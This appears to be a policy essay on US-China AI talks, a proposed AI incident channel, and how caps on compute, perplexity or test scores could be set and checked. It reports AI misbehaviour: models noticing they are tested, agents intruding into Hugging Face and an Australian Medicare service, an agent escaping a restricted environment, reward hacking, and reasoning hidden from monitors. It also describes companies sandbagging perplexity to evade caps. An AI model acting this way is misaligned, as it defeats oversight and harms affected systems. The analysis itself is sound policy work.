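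Chinese as well as Western contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) accepted that evaluation awareness had already undermined some safety tests. In one example they give, the outside tester Apollo Research found that a Claude model remarked on being tested so often that the test results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. They recommend removing clues that reveal a test and, much like the testing network's guide, recording exactly how each test was set up.

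The agreement is narrower than the word "consensus" suggests. Song and colleagues left out policy research and said their definitions applied only within their own text. Both groups of contributors wanted clearer risk thresholds, but it is much harder to agree on a number that would stop a company from releasing a model than to agree that thresholds need research.

### What scientists cannot do

Scientists and former officials cannot commit their governments. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in US-China economic talks that include AI, told NPR that such dialogues can gain time and do preparatory work but need some government support to succeed. Neither Singapore document lists a contributor from the US federal government, although several other countries' safety institutes took part.

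Chinese participants may also have less freedom to speak. Many work for state universities, government institutes or state-backed laboratories, and foreign colleagues cannot easily tell a personal opinion from an approved one. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that a "green light from the top in China" mattered for AI talks. Beijing may give its approval for reasons other than safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that it backed the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly to take part in global discussions.

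Some Chinese experts have publicly asked for more than their government had yet agreed to. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called in January 2026 for official AI talks to resume, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The two presidents agreed to this in May. Zhao may have persuaded officials in Beijing, or may have known that they already welcomed the idea.

Politics limits participation on the Western side too. An analyst quoted in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* said it had become increasingly hard to get senior Western figures to talk directly with China about AI.

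These dialogues also involve many of the same people. Bengio, Yao, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all four IDAIS statements. Eight of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee had signed at least one, and another, Chris Meserole, was a founding member of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Familiarity helps people speak frankly and saves them from starting again each time. But when the Singapore group and the IDAIS signatories recommend the same thing, a government is partly hearing the same experts twice. Officials who doubt that AI could escape human control may also wonder how many scientists who share their doubts were invited.

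## The US-China talks and the AI incident channel

Only governments can run an incident channel, though scientists and retired diplomats can propose one. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the two sides issued no joint statement and planned no joint project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on AI chips. American officials called the discussion "candid and constructive", and Chinese officials described it similarly.

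### Why the Geneva talks led nowhere

Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, which MacCarthy and Schonander describe as technical experts. China sent political and foreign-policy officials, led by the foreign ministry department that handles relations with North America. Its science, industry and internet agencies had only supporting roles. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift from AI risks to politics and trade.

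Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the Americans as generalists too, and says neither side sent an institution that could test frontier models or had authority over them. This is compatible with the more favorable account of the Americans, because an official can know technology policy well without being able to run an evaluation.

The governments also wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing saw them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. If Beijing mainly wanted the meetings to happen, it had less reason to press for results.

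The Geneva channel ended when Trump returned to office. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel's staffing, but a simpler explanation is that the incoming team was not very interested. A newspaper report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), quotes someone who got that impression when urging the team to continue the dialogue, and who called it "far more laissez-faire." After Geneva, the United States and China went more than two years without another official AI dialogue. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable given how fast the technology was developing.

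### Mythos and the Beijing summit

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released to the public. Instead, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. By July the programme, Project Glasswing, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but included no Chinese organisations.

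The Chinese government had reason to worry because an American company now had a tool for finding weaknesses in widely used software, including some used by Chinese banks and ministries. American officials had to consider that criminals might obtain such a model or that a Chinese developer might build one. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, alarm about Mythos in both capitals led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. MacCarthy and Schonander also consider the announcement the turning point.

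This resembles the origin of the Cold War hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to after the Cuban Missile Crisis, though Mythos had caused no comparable emergency. Evidence of a dangerous ability did more to restart the talks than two years of general warnings about what AI might do.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing, and on 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that they had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. The White House made no matching announcement. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them while the two countries were competing. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "non-state actors".

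Neither government gains if criminals or terrorists acquire a powerful hacking tool, so preventing this was an easy aim to share. That aim did not cover how either government might use the same tool against the other.

In June, Washington used export controls to make Anthropic disable its most advanced models. MacCarthy and Schonander call the order a setback for stable AI governance in the United States. It also showed Beijing that Washington could quickly cut off foreigners' access to a model, including access for defensive work.

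### From New York to Shenzhen

By July the governments were planning talks for September, with Bessent leading the American side. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy. He didn't expect the two sides to solve any major problems at a first meeting, but he expected them to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

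Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit. Lonergan says in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that American officials proposed a dialogue there to let each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent described the purpose as moving "from opaque to more transparency". Afterwards he called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

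Officials of similar rank now led the two delegations, which fixed one of the problems at Geneva. But Bessent and He also lead their countries' trade negotiations, and neither runs an agency that tests AI. Asia Society had warned that the Treasury had not traditionally had a major role in AI and that Bessent's small staff would be stretched.

The Washington summit ended on 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that day in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. The White House published a fact sheet late that night, and China published its own list of eight results the next day. AI was seventh on China's list.

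The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
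| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two texts are close enough that officials probably negotiated the wording together. The obvious difference is the name of the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's summary uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless if "super intelligence" is only a new name for AI. But if American officials come to reserve the term for the most powerful systems, Beijing could expect a warning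 about a weaker model that Washington thinks the channel does not cover.

Neither text limits AI or provides a way to check what the other side reports. Lonergan treats the arrangement as a confidence-building measure and not as arms control, since it would leave the balance of AI power unchanged. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make the relationship's stability last longer than the leaders' personal diplomacy.

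Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and added that people should "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. China had not publicly listed the same topics, so they were not yet a joint agenda.

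A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange, who would staff the channel, or what should happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then told NBC that they both thought guardrails were good, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. Bessent later described an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. None of the public accounts of the meeting mention progress on the incident channel.

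As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November exchange took place. Officials may have met privately. The governments could also count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, because they never said who had to attend. But an hour's conversation, with trade and Iran also on the agenda, would not have left time to compare testing methods or write a reporting procedure.

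The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they have yet to complete a deal on tariff cuts or decide the future of their trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). With that deadline so close, trade may leave little time for AI, but the leaders could still take a few minutes to name the officials who will run the channel and give them a date to finish its rules.

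### What a usable channel needs

The governments would first have to define an incident. Bessent spoke of a serious incident involving a country's own models, which implies that each government would report on systems its companies built. That works fairly well for closed American models, because the developer usually runs them and keeps records. Most leading Chinese models are open, so anyone can download one and run it abroad without the developer's knowledge. Under this definition, the United States would probably have more to report than China, even if Chinese models caused as much trouble.

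The two governments may also disagree about what counts as harm from AI. Lonergan notes that China considers AI risks to the security of the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. If a chatbot spread forbidden political claims in China, a Chinese official could see a serious incident where an American official saw free speech. Limiting the definition of an incident to unauthorised access, physical harm and loss of control over a model would avoid that disagreement.

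The channel also needs a threshold so that trivial reports don't overwhelm officials. The amount of damage is an inadequate measure because a harmless event can still look like an attack. As a hypothetical example, suppose American models get into systems without permission 1,000 times a year, and a foreign government could mistake ten of these events for a deliberate attack.

| Rule for sending an alert | Alerts a year | Dangerous misunderstandings covered |
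|---|---|---|
| Any foreign system affected | 200 | 10 of 10 |
| Serious damage abroad | 10 | 2 of 10 |
| A foreign government, military or essential service affected, whatever the damage | 30 | 9 of 10 |

The last rule misses only one of the ten dangerous events and requires far fewer alerts than the first. It works better than the damage rule because governments are most likely to suspect an attack when an intruder enters a sensitive system, even if the intruder does no damage.

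American secrecy could make it hard to agree on such a rule. According to Asia Society, the June 2026 executive order directs security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability that will determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The benchmark is classified because it could reveal what American cyber forces can do. If Washington used it to decide which incidents to report, Beijing would not know the threshold or when an American official had ignored it.

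Each country also needs someone to answer the line. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both, where the people who understand the models are not the people who can commit the government. CAISI, the American testing centre, has the most expertise in evaluating models but no power over their release. Its position has also been unstable. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his earlier work at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations.

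China has at least as many candidates, including its internet regulator, its military, and its ministries of industry, foreign affairs and state security. None is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models. Each country could appoint a small duty team with one technical expert and one official who can call a minister at night. The choice of agency would matter less than whether the other side knew whom to contact and whether that contact stayed the same after an election or reshuffle.

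A deadline for warnings would need to start when someone discovers an incident, because an incident can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic found one of its January incidents only in August. Governments would also need a reporting rule for companies, which will often know first. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days may suit a regulator, but a government that thinks it is under attack could retaliate long before then. A short first notice within 24 hours, followed by a fuller report, would be more useful.

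The recipient also has to know that the message is real. AI can now imitate voices well enough that recognizing an official's voice on the phone proves little. The governments could use equipment and codes that their staffs exchange in person, and confirm each alert through a second route, such as an embassy. Even an authentic message could be a lie, so the recipient would still have to examine its own systems.

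Finally, a warning could be dangerous. If American officials reported that a model had broken into a Chinese power company through an unknown software flaw, the report could help Chinese agencies use the same flaw elsewhere. The officials' first notice could include the affected system, the time, the internet addresses involved and a statement that nobody had ordered the intrusion. They could withhold the method until the software's maker had released a fix. The governments would also have to promise not to use an honest report as grounds for sanctions, or officials would soon stop reporting incidents.

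### The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions

In July 2026, two months before the governments agreed on the channel, agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share AI models. To the victim, agents that have escaped their operator's control can look the same as agents sent to attack. The company under attack can see what the intruder does on its systems, and the models' developer can search its own records for matching activity, but only if it knows what to look for. A government would probably depend on one of them for information.

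Beijing would have learned of the intrusion even later, from Washington or the news. A rule that required warnings only about damage to Chinese government systems would not have obliged Washington to tell Beijing, because Hugging Face is an American company. But Chinese developers publish models there. An intruder that altered their files could have affected users in many countries, and the developers might have suspected American sabotage. A sensible rule would therefore also cover intrusions into services that distribute software or models internationally, at least until investigators had ruled out tampering.

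Another incident fits the channel better. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack.

If the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's server instead, Chinese investigators would have seen an American company's system exploring a government network and looking for health data. They might reasonably have suspected espionage. If OpenAI had discovered the intrusion first, it would have needed to reach an American official who could judge the intrusion's importance and alert Beijing, ideally before the Chinese traced it, because a later warning would have sounded like an excuse.

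The incident would have qualified under the rule about government systems but not under the damage rule, because the model apparently harmed nobody. The notice would have been short and easy to check, since the ministry could compare the times and addresses with its own records. This kind of partial check is valuable because neither side has to inspect a model. A match would not prove that the intrusion was accidental, but a state conducting espionage would be unlikely to give its victim a list of the systems it had entered.

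EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond. A technical accident could then look like an attack. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University has also warned that governments could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. Because experts in both countries describe this danger, rules to prevent such mistakes would be a good place to start.

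### Whether anyone would answer

The record of US-China hotlines is discouraging. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them, although the two presidents had had a direct link since 1998. The two militaries agreed to set up their own hotline in 2008. Kurt Campbell, the White House's coordinator for Asia under Biden, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. During the balloon crisis of 2023, Chinese officers refused to use the military hotline.

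Some of this reflects a difference in policy rather than a technical failure. American officials tend to see crisis lines as most useful when relations are worst. Chinese officials have often treated contact as dependent on good relations, and have suspended it to show displeasure. They may also worry that a reliable hotline makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China.

When the Americans called in 2001 and 2023 to demand or discuss an explanation, a Chinese officer who answered risked saying the wrong thing. A warning sent over an AI channel would instead give the recipient useful information and require little in return. An official who ignored it might later have to explain why a ministry's network had gone unprotected.

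Sending the warning would be the harder step. The sender has to admit that its country's AI has done something wrong, perhaps before anyone else has noticed. Some participants in the 2023 workshop on AI confidence-building thought Chinese officials' first impulse would be to avoid blame. If so, those officials may delay the report until they are sure the other side already knows. American companies and officials also have reasons to delay, including fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. The AI channel could therefore fail because neither side sends anything, and outsiders could not distinguish this failure from a year without incidents.

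Routine use would help show whether the incident channel is working. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, so they would have noticed quickly if the other end had stopped working. The United States and China could exchange a monthly message that includes at least a count of incidents below the threshold for an alert. A country that reported zero every month while the press described accidents at its companies would lose credibility. The messages would also get staff on both sides used to hearing from each other about minor problems.

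Military contacts also appear to have improved. Senior American and Chinese commanders responsible for the western Pacific spoke by video link in September 2024, after the two governments had restored military talks. At the 2026 Washington summit, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If they finish it, the AI channel could borrow its procedures for answering and confirming messages. Keeping the two lines separate would still be wise, because warnings about AI could then continue if Beijing suspended military contacts over Taiwan, as it did in 2022.

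### Chips, copying and equal limits

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule also covers overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. It took effect on the day the presidents met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

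American officials defend such rules as a way to keep their lead over a rival, which may also make Washington more confident about talking. Bessent made both arguments. In May he said that China was "substantially behind" and presented talks between the two leading AI powers as a natural next step. In November he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official would see the same lead as a reason to catch up before agreeing to anything.

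MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours much tighter controls, agrees that the talks should not cover them and that stricter controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. Separating the two issues is practical, but both sides have to accept it. China raised chip controls in Geneva, and it has little reason to stop raising them while the United States keeps tightening them around summits.

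Distillation causes resentment in the other direction. A developer distils a model by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than training one from scratch. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Asia Society lists Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure and the distillation of American frontier models among the disputes that make cybersecurity especially sensitive to discuss.

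The dispute affects safety as well as profits. A distilled model may acquire some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. The dispute also affects what testers can exchange, because detailed transcripts of a strong closed model solving hard problems are what a company would want for distillation. American testers might share their methods and scores with Chinese colleagues but withhold the transcripts, which are often the best way to learn why two laboratories disagree.

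China's demand that limits apply equally to both countries is another difficulty. In its September summary, China says it wants a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Bessent has also spoken of "balance and reciprocity". But equal treatment can mean several things when the two sides start from different positions. The UN panel estimates that the United States had five times as much computing power as China in the largest known AI clusters in 2025.

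If both countries accepted a cap at China's level, the United States would give up four-fifths of its computing power in those clusters and China would give up none. If both cut theirs by a fifth, the United States would keep its fivefold lead. Each government could call the option it preferred fair. A duty to report incidents is easier to make equal because both sides can follow the same rule however much computing power they have, though the difference between open and closed models would still affect how much each could report.

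### How much to ask of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the US and Chinese governments should begin with regular talks between technical experts. The experts would discuss a short list of risks, such as hacking, help with weapons, and unreliable models in critical infrastructure, and compare how each side tests for and reduces them. Neither side would make its precautions conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, and cite the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model.

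This approach suits governments that have little trust in each other. Neither side makes concessions that the other has to verify, and a government loses little if the other side contributes nothing. But it works only for precautions a country would take anyway. If a company could gain a decisive advantage by releasing a model early, its government would learn from the exchange how to test the model but would have no new reason to delay the release.

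McGuire wants the talks to aim higher, with one goal being agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI" in return for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". If AI development itself is the danger, shared testing advice will not be enough and limits will be necessary. But the difference between "some" and "modest" is unlikely to appeal to a government that insists on equal treatment, and neither side can yet measure the other's capabilities well enough to know whether it is keeping to such a deal.

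Triolo takes a position between these two. He thinks the governments could set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July that this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed to establish an incident channel, which is part of what Triolo thought possible. But they have set no red lines and the channel has no public rules, so MacCarthy and Schonander's more cautious forecast may still prove right in practice.

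The channel also shows that a purely technical exchange is hard to separate from a negotiation. Experts can compare definitions of an incident without committing anyone. Once the governments adopt a definition for the channel, each has accepted an obligation and will notice if the other ignores it. That obligation is much smaller than a limit on development, but it would give both sides some practice in making and keeping a rule about AI.

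Opponents fear that talks would help a rival, because Chinese officials could learn how Americans find dangerous abilities in a model or use the prospect of cooperation to seek better chips. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who reply that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for American participation, but Beijing has the same reason to take part. If either side mainly wants to collect intelligence, its experts will ask many questions and answer few.

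Choosing the right subject can reduce this problem. The two countries reopened the talks because of Mythos's hacking ability, but hacking is the subject on which each has the most to hide and the most accusations to make against the other. Asia Society suggests that work on biological and nuclear risks may be easier, because neither government wants dangerous knowledge in these fields to spread. The United States has some experience of separating what it can share from what it cannot. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. The agency and the company also developed a filter to detect dangerous nuclear questions, and are sharing their method with other developers through an industry group.

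Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. Asia Society expects it to take at least one to two years to build a working set of expert exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. The governments could have a basic incident channel much sooner, because it needs only a few trained people, an agreed form and a secure line.

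## Limits on AI development that other states could check

Under the incident channel, the United States and China are supposed to warn each other when something goes wrong, but the channel does not limit what either can build. A limit on development would demand much more of them, and they have not agreed on one. In November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits on their own industry, and their companies then disagreed publicly about what to measure. This disagreement matters to governments too, because a state can check whether a rival is keeping to a limit only if it can measure what is limited.

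### Training compute

Compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, is the simplest thing to limit. Developers count it in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify models powerful enough that their developers must meet safety duties. Neither law forbids companies from using more, but a treaty could make the same number a limit.

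A training run of 10²⁶ operations is hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can realistically perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a single chip would need almost 8,000 years. A developer who wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

But compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face intrusion outside regulation.

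The disclosure covers "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, thinks Mythos and Fable probably did.

Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. This would cover more of the models that matter but also make a treaty harder to check, because a run that size takes about 2,900 chips for 100 days and draws about four megawatts, as much as many ordinary industrial buildings use.

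### Test scores

Governments care about what a model can do, so they could limit its test scores instead. But models soon get close to the top score on any single test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 2020, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 43.9% that year to 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%.

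Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale, so that harder tests can still measure progress once models score near the maximum on the easier ones. An index would still be a weak basis for a treaty. Inspectors would depend on the developer to give them its best model, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. They would also get the score only after training, when somebody could already copy the model.

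### Perplexity

OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which describes modern AI development as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, adopted the proposal for limits on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

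Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Later stages, especially reinforcement learning, reward it for solving problems and behaving well. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, on text the model has not seen. For each word, they look up the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities:

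perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a text has four words, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the inverse of that is 4, which is the model's perplexity on the text. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, which ranks models in the same order.

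Perplexity has some advantages as the basis for a limit. It sums up broad ability in one number, is slower to reach a ceiling than most tests, and may signal abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which OpenAI considers a potentially risky stage.

Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they do not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

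Perplexity is also hard to compare across developers, because their models break text into pieces differently. If a second model split the four words above into eight pieces and gave the whole text the same probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be lower, at 2, even though it predicted the text no better. Measuring perplexity per character on a shared text would fix this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could easily prepare such a text (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

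### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The table gives figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

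| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

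Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap on those scores at GPT-4's level would therefore have done little to slow the company over that period. It would do more now, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved rapidly since GPT-5.3.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a cap would not affect, using 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If the leading closed models behave similarly, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially since developers under a cap would put more effort into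 the later stages.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business. Companies usually want to score well on tests, but under a cap they would want to seem less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign a probability of zero to any word containing that letter, which would make its perplexity infinite however capable it was. Smaller changes to the training method could distort perplexity less obviously, and customers would not notice because they don't choose models by perplexity. By contrast, a company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying.

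Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could probably catch the worst attempts to evade such limits by reading the training code and data, and perhaps by training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. That might work for an American auditor at an American company. But Chinese auditors there would be reading some of the industry's most valuable secrets, a much greater intrusion than counting chips.

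Kaplan's last objection is about safety. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would probably rely more on reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat for high scores. Results from four Claude models that went through the same later training partly support his view. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, and the score fell with each larger model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

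This evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may only have looked better. Kaplan acknowledges that the results are preliminary. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning where no monitor can read it. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors would improve too.

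Instead of a single limit, Kaplan would combine loss, used as an early warning, with capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also wants more attention to monitoring and to AI's share of research work. A combination is harder to game, but governments would have to negotiate and check more measurements.

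Larsen and colleagues warn that, under a cap, researchers would keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company or country that broke the agreement could then apply them all at once and quickly catch up to the level it would have reached without the cap. This would particularly worry a rival state. Larsen and colleagues still support a cap because a delay gives people more time to prepare, but they would prefer one that also slowed research into new training methods.

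Publishing the figures was useful because a foreign government that tested only public models would have underestimated Anthropic. The company revealed three unreleased models, the best of which scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Both companies gave competitors valuable information, as Pachocki acknowledged, but other states still have to trust the companies' numbers.

### The pacing proposals

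These arguments were part of a wider debate in 2026 about "pacing", or slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

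On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for American legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

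Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin reports that an AI agent broke out of a restricted environment at OpenAI in September, and that OpenAI says it responded by temporarily halting work on its strongest models.

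A foreign government could not confirm any of these pauses from outside. A company keeps its data centres running during a 14-day pause, and only the people and software inside can see whether a new model is helping with research. Embedded evaluators could see this, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting them, but the Chinese government would have little reason to rely on evaluators chosen in the United States.

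### How another state could check

Most research on international verification has therefore concentrated on chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave the first detailed technical design for this approach. It was meant to let inspectors detect a forbidden training run without seeing a company's data or methods, and without monitoring anybody's home computer. Later researchers have added other methods, which would fit together in roughly five steps.

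**Declaring chips and data centres.** Each state would list its large AI data centres and the number, type and serial numbers of the chips in each. Other states could compare the list with sales records, satellite images and electricity use. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so factory records would be another check. China makes some of its own AI chips, so both countries would have to open their manufacturers' records.

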